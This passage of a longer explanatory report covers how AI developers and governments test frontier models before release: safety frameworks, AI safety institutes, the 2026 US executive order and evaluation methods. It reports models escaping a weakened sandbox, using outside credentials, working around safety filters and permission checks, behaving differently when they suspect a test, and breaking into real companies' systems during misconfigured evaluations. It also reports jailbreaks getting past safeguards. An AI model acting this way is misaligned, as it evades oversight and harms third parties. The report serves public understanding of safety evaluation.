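The first safety frameworks were meant to fill this gap. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3, which required tighter security and stronger safeguards, if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Anthropic promised to test for these abilities during training each time the effective computing power had grown fourfold, and to pause if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready.

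OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. It covered cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and rated each risk low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing one only if every rating was high or lower.

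GPT-4's testers had produced a long list of findings, and OpenAI had decided case by case how to respond. Under a framework, a company announced in advance which findings it would act on and how. Outsiders could then compare what the company did with what it had promised. But companies still set the thresholds, ran most of the tests and interpreted the results, and they later rewrote the frameworks.

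### Governments start testing

Governments began by asking companies for promises. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including one on red teaming that Anthropic has said it supported. By then Anthropic had let ARC test its models and had hired an outside contractor to look for misuse that might threaten national security.

In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause serious harm. A smaller group of governments and leading developers also agreed that governments should have a role in testing models before release. The United Kingdom announced its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) at the time, building on a task force it had set up earlier that year. The United States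 announced its own institute (US AISI), which became part of NIST, the standards agency that had tested face recognition software years earlier.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework like those Anthropic and OpenAI already had, to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or release a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below them. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes thresholds as an area where governments have a significant role, a view that 27 countries and the European Union had endorsed in Seoul.

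In its first year, UK AISI published results for four large language models and carried out several pre-release tests. Developers' launch schedules left little time for careful work, so the institute tried out a tiered system. Automated tests came first and took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If they showed a worrying jump in ability, staff would spend another week or two trying to draw out more of it by hand and inventing new attacks. The most serious cases would get several weeks of expert red teaming, and perhaps an uplift study.

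A quick test might miss something, and the slower tests might never happen. UK AISI listed this risk among its open scientific questions. It also thought the science was "too nascent" for an independent test to certify that a system was safe.

Anthropic was the first company to have a model tested by both institutes. Before it released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, UK AISI tested a nearly finished version and shared the results with its American counterpart. A forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, suggested that the institute had probably had only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. It warned that users with more time and better techniques might later find dangerous abilities that the testers had missed.

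Both institutes tested the upgraded version of the same model before its release on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms this and adds that METR made its own assessment. The institutes published their results on 19 November, four weeks after the release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes the institutes as having run "separate but complementary tests", so "joint" was a loose description.

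The testers checked whether the model could help with biology, carry out cyberattacks, and write software or develop AI, and how well its safeguards held up. In the safeguard tests, US AISI (2024) had a language model grade the answers, much as DeepMind had used one to score offensive replies in 2022.

The American testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and in most cases the model gave answers it should have refused. In biology, the model did much better when it had software for analysing DNA and proteins, and on some tasks it could match human experts. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stronger regulation, called the results in both areas alarming. But a model that is good at biology research can't necessarily help someone build a weapon, and researchers had broken the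 safeguards of other companies' models in similar ways.

Anthropic had classed the model at level 2 of its policy, and Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, Expands AI with 'Computer Use'* (2024) linked the institutes' testing to that standard. But the institutes were measuring abilities and weaknesses, and Anthropic still decided whether to release the model. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a second joint report, on OpenAI's o1.

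## What drove the shift?

No law required OpenAI to have outside experts attack GPT-4 in August 2022. Researchers, officials and critics have offered different explanations for the move to testing before release, and more than one may be right. Dates help to sort these explanations, because an event in 2023 can't have caused a test in 2022.

### Harms that cannot be undone

One argument for testing early is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Testing before release can reveal some of the harm while the technology is still easy to change.

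The argument for testing before release is strongest for models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and train away its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copies back. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in 2019 partly because of this. The argument also applies to models that run on a company's own servers, because the company can switch off the model but can't undo a theft that somebody has already committed with its help.

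The difficulty of undoing a release is a good reason to test beforehand, but it doesn't explain the timing of the shift, because Collingridge's dilemma applied just as much when Microsoft launched Tay in 2016. It also doesn't explain which developers tested first. If fear of irreversible release had been the main cause, companies that publish their models' weights should have been first, but the best-known early tests were of GPT-4, which OpenAI kept on its own servers.

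### Public failures

Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, in November 2022. Users quickly got it to write fluent but false science. Meta took down the public demonstration after three days, although researchers could still download the model. In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to early users. It threatened some of them, and it told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. In response, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns.

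Feffer and colleagues think that well-publicised cases of discriminatory text and stereotyped images strengthened public worries about generative AI, and that developers and officials presented red teaming as part of their response.

Public failures such as Galactica and the Bing chatbot probably help explain why politicians took an interest in 2023, but the tests had already started. OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4 three months before Galactica appeared and six months before the Bing chatbot did. Microsoft had also red-teamed the Bing chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4, before releasing it. Feffer and colleagues, who included this exercise among the six they studied, note that some of the early work was open-ended exploration of the underlying model more than an effort to break it.

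### Borrowed methods and worried researchers

Red teaming came to AI from the military by way of computer security. By the 1960s, the US military was running exercises in which a "red team" played the Soviet Union against a blue team playing the United States. Security specialists later used the idea to think through how an attacker might get into a computer system. AI developers borrowed their vocabulary and some of their practices. Anthropic, for example, tried out a process for privately reporting weaknesses to those affected, as security researchers do with software flaws.

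Security work explains the form of the tests better than their timing, since its methods had been available for decades. Those methods also don't transfer perfectly to AI, because people often disagree about what counts as a harmful answer, while they usually agree on what counts as a break-in. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers on attacking generative AI and found that 69 dealt only with risks that people may reasonably dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with failures that almost anyone would recognise, such as leaking private data.

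Fixing flaws was also less routine than in computer security. When researchers found that they could make ChatGPT reveal its training data, they told OpenAI and published 90 days later. OpenAI changed the product only after the paper came out.

People who feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe had more influence on what the tests looked for. Some had founded Anthropic and ARC in 2021, and others worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that shared their concern, gave ARC grants in 2022. Their influence shows in the tests of GPT-4, in which ARC checked whether the model could copy itself to rented servers, although no customer had complained of a chatbot doing this. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of staff at leading AI laboratories in which 98% agreed that these laboratories should commission outside red teams before releasing powerful models.

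This explanation best fits the timing of the shift's start, because these people were in place just before the testing began. But it doesn't explain why companies with products to sell gave them access, or why so much red teaming focused on offensive language, which has little to do with catastrophe.

### Government demand

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test new models before release for dangers including biological weapons and cyberattacks. The promise covered only future models more powerful than any already on the market.

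President Joe Biden followed in October with Executive Order 14110. It mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under this definition, dedicated teams usually do the testing with adversarial methods, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. They might look for discriminatory answers, unexpected behaviour or openings for misuse. Developers of the largest models had to report their red-team results to the government, and the Commerce Department had to produce guidelines for testing.

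Feffer and colleagues had found little agreement on what red teaming involves, and they thought the definition was too vague to build rules on. They also read the public comments NIST had requested on red teaming and found that even companies with experience of it wanted more concrete guidance.

The commitments came 11 months after OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4, so government demand can't explain the start of the shift. But it helps explain why testing spread in 2023 and 2024, when governments set up their own institutes and got more companies to make public promises.

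President Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 tested this explanation. His administration revoked Biden's order within hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a further order on his fourth day, titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Companies kept testing, though they could have stopped if Washington's requirements had been their only reason. OpenAI published the results of pre-release tests when it released GPT-5 that August.

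### The companies' own interest

A company may test its models to protect its reputation, to reassure customers or to persuade politicians that new laws are unnecessary. Companies are open about some of these motives. When Microsoft agreed to government testing in 2026, its head of responsible AI, Natasha Crampton, called rigorous testing "essential to building trust and confidence", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

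The claim about laws is harder to assess. Self-interest could lead a company to support regulation or to oppose it, so neither is strong evidence of its motive. Companies that test to prevent regulation should oppose binding rules, but Anthropic backed a California law on AI transparency, lobbied against a ten-year ban on state AI rules and gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for stricter oversight. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would hold back its competitors.

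Two critiques from 2024 examine how companies use safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether developers could pass off ordinary improvements in their models' abilities as progress on safety. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They put these in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave PC₁, the direction in which the models' scores differed most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation. Model i's capabilities score is its position along that direction, (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

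For each safety benchmark, the researchers then compared the models' ranking on safety with their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
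|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get past its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer a user favours | −66.8% |
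| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose closely with general ability, so a developer could build a bigger model, score higher and announce a gain in safety. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for treating one part of a bias test as a safety measure, when the test's makers had included that part only for comparison and its scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability. They named public relations as one cause of this safetywashing, especially when the public or regulators are pressing a company. They also blamed researchers who describe ordinary work as safety research to win grants, and the habit of counting anything a safety team publishes as safety work.

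The best reply comes from Ren and colleagues' own data. Scores on the tests closest to a release decision, for weapons knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks, correlate negatively with general capability, so a company can't improve them just by making a model more capable. Improvement on a test that correlates highly with capability can still be worthwhile. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for patients even if the gain came from its size. Ren and colleagues also didn't study why companies chose their tests, only whether companies could present capability gains as safety progress.

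In the other critique, Feffer and colleagues argued that offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safe without protecting them much. All six exercises they studied found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The public could see specific examples from only half of the exercises, and it was often hard to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. They also saw a conflict of interest, since a company's own staff may never recommend stopping a launch, while outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to stop one.

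But a developer can respond to a bad finding without cancelling the release, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4 to refuse more requests. Feffer and colleagues also reported that, in every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They called existing evaluations necessary though perhaps not sufficient, and acknowledged that companies may do more than they disclose. Their criticism therefore applies most strongly to treating red teaming as proof of safety.

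### The American turn of 2026

In early 2026 the Trump administration still opposed new AI rules. Its legislative framework, published on 20 March, would have left American companies largely free to race ahead of China, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that the model had identified thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic limited access to selected companies, including Apple and Google, so they could look for flaws in important software.

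Within three days, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks. On 17 April, administration officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to work with CAISI on testing before release. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines in the United States.

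The White House then prepared an executive order for a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government up to 90 days' access to a model before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, attributes this to objections from Silicon Valley, which Sacks and others conveyed by phone in the final hours. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Trump said he was worried about America's lead over China.

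He signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the maximum to 30 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order covers only models that reach a threshold on a classified test of hacking ability, and it rules out compulsory licensing.

The hosts of The CyberWire's *Caveat* (2026), a podcast on security law, credited the policy change solely to Mythos. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* notes that the order doesn't name the model. However, a House Republican Policy Committee summary (2026) describes the same danger: models that can find unknown flaws and exploit them with little human help.

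Mythos alone can't explain the shift, though, because it was just as capable on 21 May, when Trump refused to sign, as on 2 June, when he signed. The shorter review period suggests that Mythos led the government to consider testing and that the industry influenced the terms. The Week's *AI* cites The Verge's argument that Sacks's departure from his post in March and new AI rules in other countries also mattered. GZERO Media adds that voters were increasingly worried about jobs and the cost of electricity. These changes overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate. But only Mythos readily explains why the government chose to test for hacking.

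The summer's incidents came after the June order, so they can't have caused it. Later that month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users had got past their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both offline for more than two weeks (*White House to host meeting on new AI review regime*, 2026). In July, AI agents broke into real companies. The White House finished its testing framework a few weeks later, but the June order had already set the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The incidents may have made the plan harder to abandon, but it is difficult to tell whether they changed its contents, because the government still hadn't published the framework in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

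Public failure therefore explains little of the June order, which came before any known disaster involving Mythos. Fear of irreversible harm explains the order better, since patching software after an attack doesn't recover stolen money or data. The researchers who had argued for testing dangerous capabilities probably influenced it too, since a developer's warning before general release alarmed Washington.

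The companies' interests differed. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI went further and called for compulsory government testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributed this to both sincere concern and self-interest, because such a rule would favour large American companies over smaller firms and cheaper Chinese models. But many in the industry had expected Trump to leave them alone, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some now missed Biden's approach. Such widespread discontent would be odd if companies had planned the shift for their own benefit.

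The government may also have wanted more than safety. GZERO Media suggested that the White House became friendlier to Anthropic partly because it wanted to use Mythos. A second Just Security article stresses that the 30 days come before a developer shares a model with "trusted partners", not necessarily before public release. Officials help choose those partners, who may keep their privileged access indefinitely, so the order could let the government influence who gets the best models and when. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this power against companies they were in conflict with. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House's influence over testing had grown. It said officials at the government's testing centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,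 had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

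## How does a safety evaluation before release work now?

Before each release, developers of the most capable models now follow roughly the same procedure. They describe a harm they fear, choose tasks relevant to it, try to get the best performance they can from the model, and compare the results with what people can do. Then they judge whether the model has crossed a threshold, test its safeguards, decide who may use the model, and publish a system card, which describes the tests.

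Anthropic followed these steps for a model it released on 9 November 2026 under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards in those two fields, and organisations must apply to use it.

### Turning a fear into a task

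A developer first has to describe who might do what with the model's help, because a claim like "AI could help terrorists" is too vague to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

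The two thresholds call for different tests. A beginner needs correct instructions and help when an experiment goes wrong, so for CB-1 a tester can check whether the model provides both. For CB-2, the tester has to judge whether the model's scientific ideas are good.

Testers can't ask a model to design a real weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. For CB-2, Anthropic's September card lists a test of modelling and designing RNA sequences and another on the protein shell of AAV, a virus that doctors use to carry gene therapy into cells. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for the life sciences, includes an AAV test with the same name as Anthropic's and one on solving problems in virology experiments. Such tasks are fairly safe to run and write about, but the tester has to assume that a model's skill at them is some guide to its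 skill at the dangerous ones.

Automated tests also can't show what skilled people could achieve with the model's help, so Anthropic runs exercises with human participants. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results for Mythos 5.2 from its system card. Sixteen participants worked on a problem about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen on a problem about rare earths, a group of metals. Teams used the model and submitted reports, which graders scored on feasibility and other criteria.

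### Getting the model's best performance

Developers run many capability tests on a version of the model with few or no safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Anthropic calls one such version "helpful-only". It also gives outside testers a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both.

Performance depends on more than training. Teams in the Mythos 5.2 exercise reported significant practical problems, some caused by the software around the model and the tools it used. They might have written better reports if the software had worked better, so the exercise gives a minimum for what people can do with Mythos 5.2. The maximum may be a good deal higher.

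The version testers receive can also differ from the one released. Before release, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's new model under the name "Model 3 Early". According to thezvi, this version was stronger at AI research than the released model. Testing a stronger version is cautious, but the results don't exactly describe the product.

### People as the yardstick

A score of 60% on a set of biology problems is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same problems. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, the graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September, was 8.4 days. Thirteen of the 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem and 14 of the 16 on the rare-earth problem said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.

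This suggests the model saves a lot of time. But both results are people's guesses about how the work would have gone without it, and someone who has just spent hours with a helpful tool may overrate it. A control group working without the model would have shown the difference directly.

The graders were less impressed with the quality of the work. No report on any model so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 often cited research only shallowly connected to the problem, and it overestimated how new its small variations on existing work were. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing research and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas and details mattered. This matters for CB-2, which is about replacing rare experts, because such judgement is a large part of an expert's value.

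### Has the model crossed the line?

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. It had decided the same about its two previous leading models, placing both at CB-1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains the reasoning most clearly. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in that model.

thezvi agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but complained that Anthropic hadn't named a result that would have led to the opposite one. This matters because each model is usually only a little better than the last. If the company always asks whether the new model differs much from its predecessor, a long series of small steps could take it past the threshold without any single release looking like the one that crossed it. The thresholds themselves also move. By August 2026, according to the contents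 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had updated its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and its threshold for automating AI research.

Naming a score in advance would make the decision easier to check, but it wouldn't remove the need for judgement. One of Anthropic's tests measures how well a model can plan and run a covert influence campaign. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive, because the test seemed to have become so easy that it no longer separated strong models, and because the campaign's targets were simulated people. These objections are reasonable, but if simulated people are a poor guide to how real people respond, a low score would also have been weak evidence that the model was safe.

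A numerical threshold is also hard to apply when the measurement is imprecise. Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a doubling of the company's rate of progress. A few days before the November release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. thezvi also cites an estimate of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. That interval includes 2, so the estimate can't establish whether the rate had doubled.

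Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that it did not believe the model had doubled its overall rate of progress. thezvi called this untenable, although METR's estimate was for a newer internal model. The day after the release, Anthropic declared in an investor filing that it had met the threshold, based on the acceleration it expected from future models. Its policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

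OpenAI arranges its tests by capability threshold. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has separate chapters for the tests it uses to assess High and Critical biological capabilities, so readers can at least see which evidence OpenAI considers relevant to each decision.

### When the danger is the model's own behaviour

Besides testing whether people could misuse a model to cause harm, developers test whether the model will break rules by itself. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to contain whatever runs inside it. The company deliberately weakened the sandbox. The model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping, so a well-behaved model has to leave those unfinished.

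Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The rate was 39% for Mythos 5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1, but only 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. This looks like a large improvement in a few months, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic said made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

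These percentages are useful for comparing models, but they don't predict how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or starting helper programs with the permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. The model had gone outside the sandbox in 21% of the test scenarios. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they count different kinds of behaviour and Anthropic had designed the scenarios to tempt the model.

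No single test can show that a model won't turn against its developer, so Anthropic makes this case with a written argument. The August risk report rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that the expected harm from their known bad tendencies is low. With each new model, the company describes only what has changed. Mythos 5.2 was better at covert work than earlier models, which weakened parts of the argument, but Anthropic judged that the conclusions still held. thezvi liked this way of reporting but feared that the company could keep dismissing small changes until the original argument was no longer believable.

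### With safeguards and without

Developers test a model both without its safeguards, to find out what it can do, and with them, to find out what the public can get from it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes testing without safeguards as standard in cybersecurity. The distinction is unusually clear with Fable and Mythos, because Anthropic can test the less restricted version for ability and the public version for what ordinary users will experience.

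Suppose two developers each report that their model gave useful help with 2% of dangerous requests. Without safeguards, the first model would have helped with 3%, because it knows very little about the subject, and the second with 80%. If someone gets past the safeguards or steals the model, the second model will give useful help forty times as often, while the first model's rate will barely change. A reader who sees only the 2% can't tell that the second developer depends almost entirely on its safeguards.

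If a developer publishes only the 80%, its report is also incomplete. That figure describes a version the public will never use, and outsiders can't judge from it whether the safeguards are strong enough to justify the release.

Reporting results both with and without a model's safety instructions also shows how much its good behaviour depends on them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports tests in which GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's model for authorised security testing, had the chance to attack a service outside its assignment. It left the service alone in 99.93% of tests without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds at release, and in 100% with them. At a failure rate of 0.07%, a model given the same chance 10,000 times would attack about seven times, a risk that the 100% score alone would not reveal.

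Anthropic found a similar dependence in Mythos 5.1. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. It handled such requests better on the company's own website, where it received written safety instructions. A business that builds a product on the model without those instructions would get the worse behaviour.

Sometimes a developer reports only one of the two results. Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 behaves when it writes code or operates a computer, without the extra safeguards that customers' versions have. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work most often but refused malicious requests least often. Without results that include the safeguards, the tests don't show whether Opus 5.5 is riskier in use or whether the safeguards make up the difference.

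Testing a model without safeguards is also risky, because the test environment then has to contain it. In four cybersecurity evaluations, a misconfiguration left Claude models connected to the open internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they broke into real companies' systems.

### From safeguard tests to a system card

A safeguard can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one, and a developer can easily reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. In early testing, Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. These figures alone don't show whether the filters became more accurate or more lenient. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean the filters became more accurate.

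Robustness is harder to measure than blocked requests. Anthropic and outside testers tried to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards, and the company reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. This means that these testers didn't find one in the time they had.

The developer then decides whether to release the model, who can use it and for what. Anthropic admitted some uncertainty about whether Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and it kept the same biological safeguards on the public version as on Fable 5. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and high-risk security work, such as writing programs that exploit flaws. A less capable model answers the blocked requests instead, Claude Opus 5 for biology and Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. Vetted organisations can apply for access to Mythos. A developer can therefore match access to the danger it has measured, if the measurements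 and the vetting are good.

Finally, the developer publishes the card. The one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and also covers mental health, political bias and child safety, among other subjects. Anthropic ran most of the tests in it. Cards can contain errors. The day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed Washington in April, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to the wrong model and corrected its account of an outside group's findings.

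Some outsiders now study the system cards themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by a centre for AI security, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers examined how open and easy to verify the reporting was, but didn't test the models. Such a review can find gaps in a company's disclosures, but it can't show whether the reported scores are correct.

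### A simulated company network

Many tests of hacking ability set one small problem at a time. Help Net Security describes an Anthropic benchmark in which models look for 1,829 already published flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 without safeguards found 81.3%. Finding flaws is an important skill, but an attacker also has to get into a network, move between machines and recover from mistakes.

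UK AISI built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to test these skills together. The model has to complete a chain of 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole chain, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. In May, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10.

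The institute also counted how many steps each model completed. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If the institute had counted only completed chains, every earlier model would have scored zero, and the progress would have looked sudden. Counting steps shows steadier progress and gives testers some warning before a model completes the chain. The rise from three successes to six could partly be luck, since ten runs is a small sample.

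The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company might have staff watching for intruders and software that reacts to suspicious activity, so UK AISI said it couldn't be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. The results are good evidence that the model could take over a small, poorly defended network once someone had given it access. That is still a serious ability because many organisations have weak defences.

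### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether a model could help a beginner do dangerous laboratory work, the fear behind a threshold like CB-1. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little experience worked in a real laboratory on a set of tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to a group that could use language models or a control group that had only the internet. They registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't switch to a more favorable measure of success afterwards.

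Four of the people with language models (5.2%) completed the central series of tasks, compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6%). The difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.759).

The group with language models had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, although this too could have been chance (p = 0.059). When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62, which would mean they made it much more likely.

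The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. So few people finished that even if the models had doubled the completion rate, the result would probably have looked like chance.

The trial also doesn't show whether Anthropic was right to place its models of September 2026 at CB-1. Those models were more than a year newer, and Anthropic's threshold concerns whether a model could help a person with basic technical training, who may know more than the volunteers did. But the trial does give a reason to be careful with benchmark scores, because by 2025 language models were doing very well on written biology questions, and this ability didn't lead to clear success in the laboratory.

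A trial like this is also slow. The participants worked through the summer of 2025, and the results appeared the following February, after developers had released newer models. A developer that wants to launch in a few weeks can't wait that long, which helps explain why companies rely on shorter exercises and on experts' estimates of the time saved.

### What each instrument can show

| Instrument | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
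|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How models compare on the same tasks, and whether an ability is growing from one version to the next | Whether people could use that ability to cause harm; how strong models differ once they all score near the top |
| Red teaming | That a particular weakness exists | That no other weakness exists; how often ordinary users would meet the one that testers found |
| Agent task, such as UK AISI's network | Whether a model can complete a long piece of work by itself under the conditions of the test | Whether it would succeed against people who are trying to stop it |
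| Human trial, such as the one by Hong and colleagues | How much a model helped people like the participants, compared with a control group | How much a newer model would help, or how much a more skilled person would gain; whether there is a modest effect, if few people succeed |
| Propensity test | How often a model breaks a rule in the chosen scenarios, and whether a newer model does so less often | How often it will break rules in real use, especially if it suspects a test |
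| Safeguard test | Which attacks get through, and how many harmless requests the safeguard blocks | Whether an attack that nobody has tried would work; what the model could do without the safeguard |

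## Who does the testing, and what may they see and publish?

A developer's own employees run most of the tests reported in its system card. Contractors, nonprofits and similar research groups, and government institutes run the others. In nearly every case, these outsiders can test an unreleased model only because the developer has agreed. The developer therefore has a lot of influence over what they see, and often over what they publish.

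### Four kinds of tester

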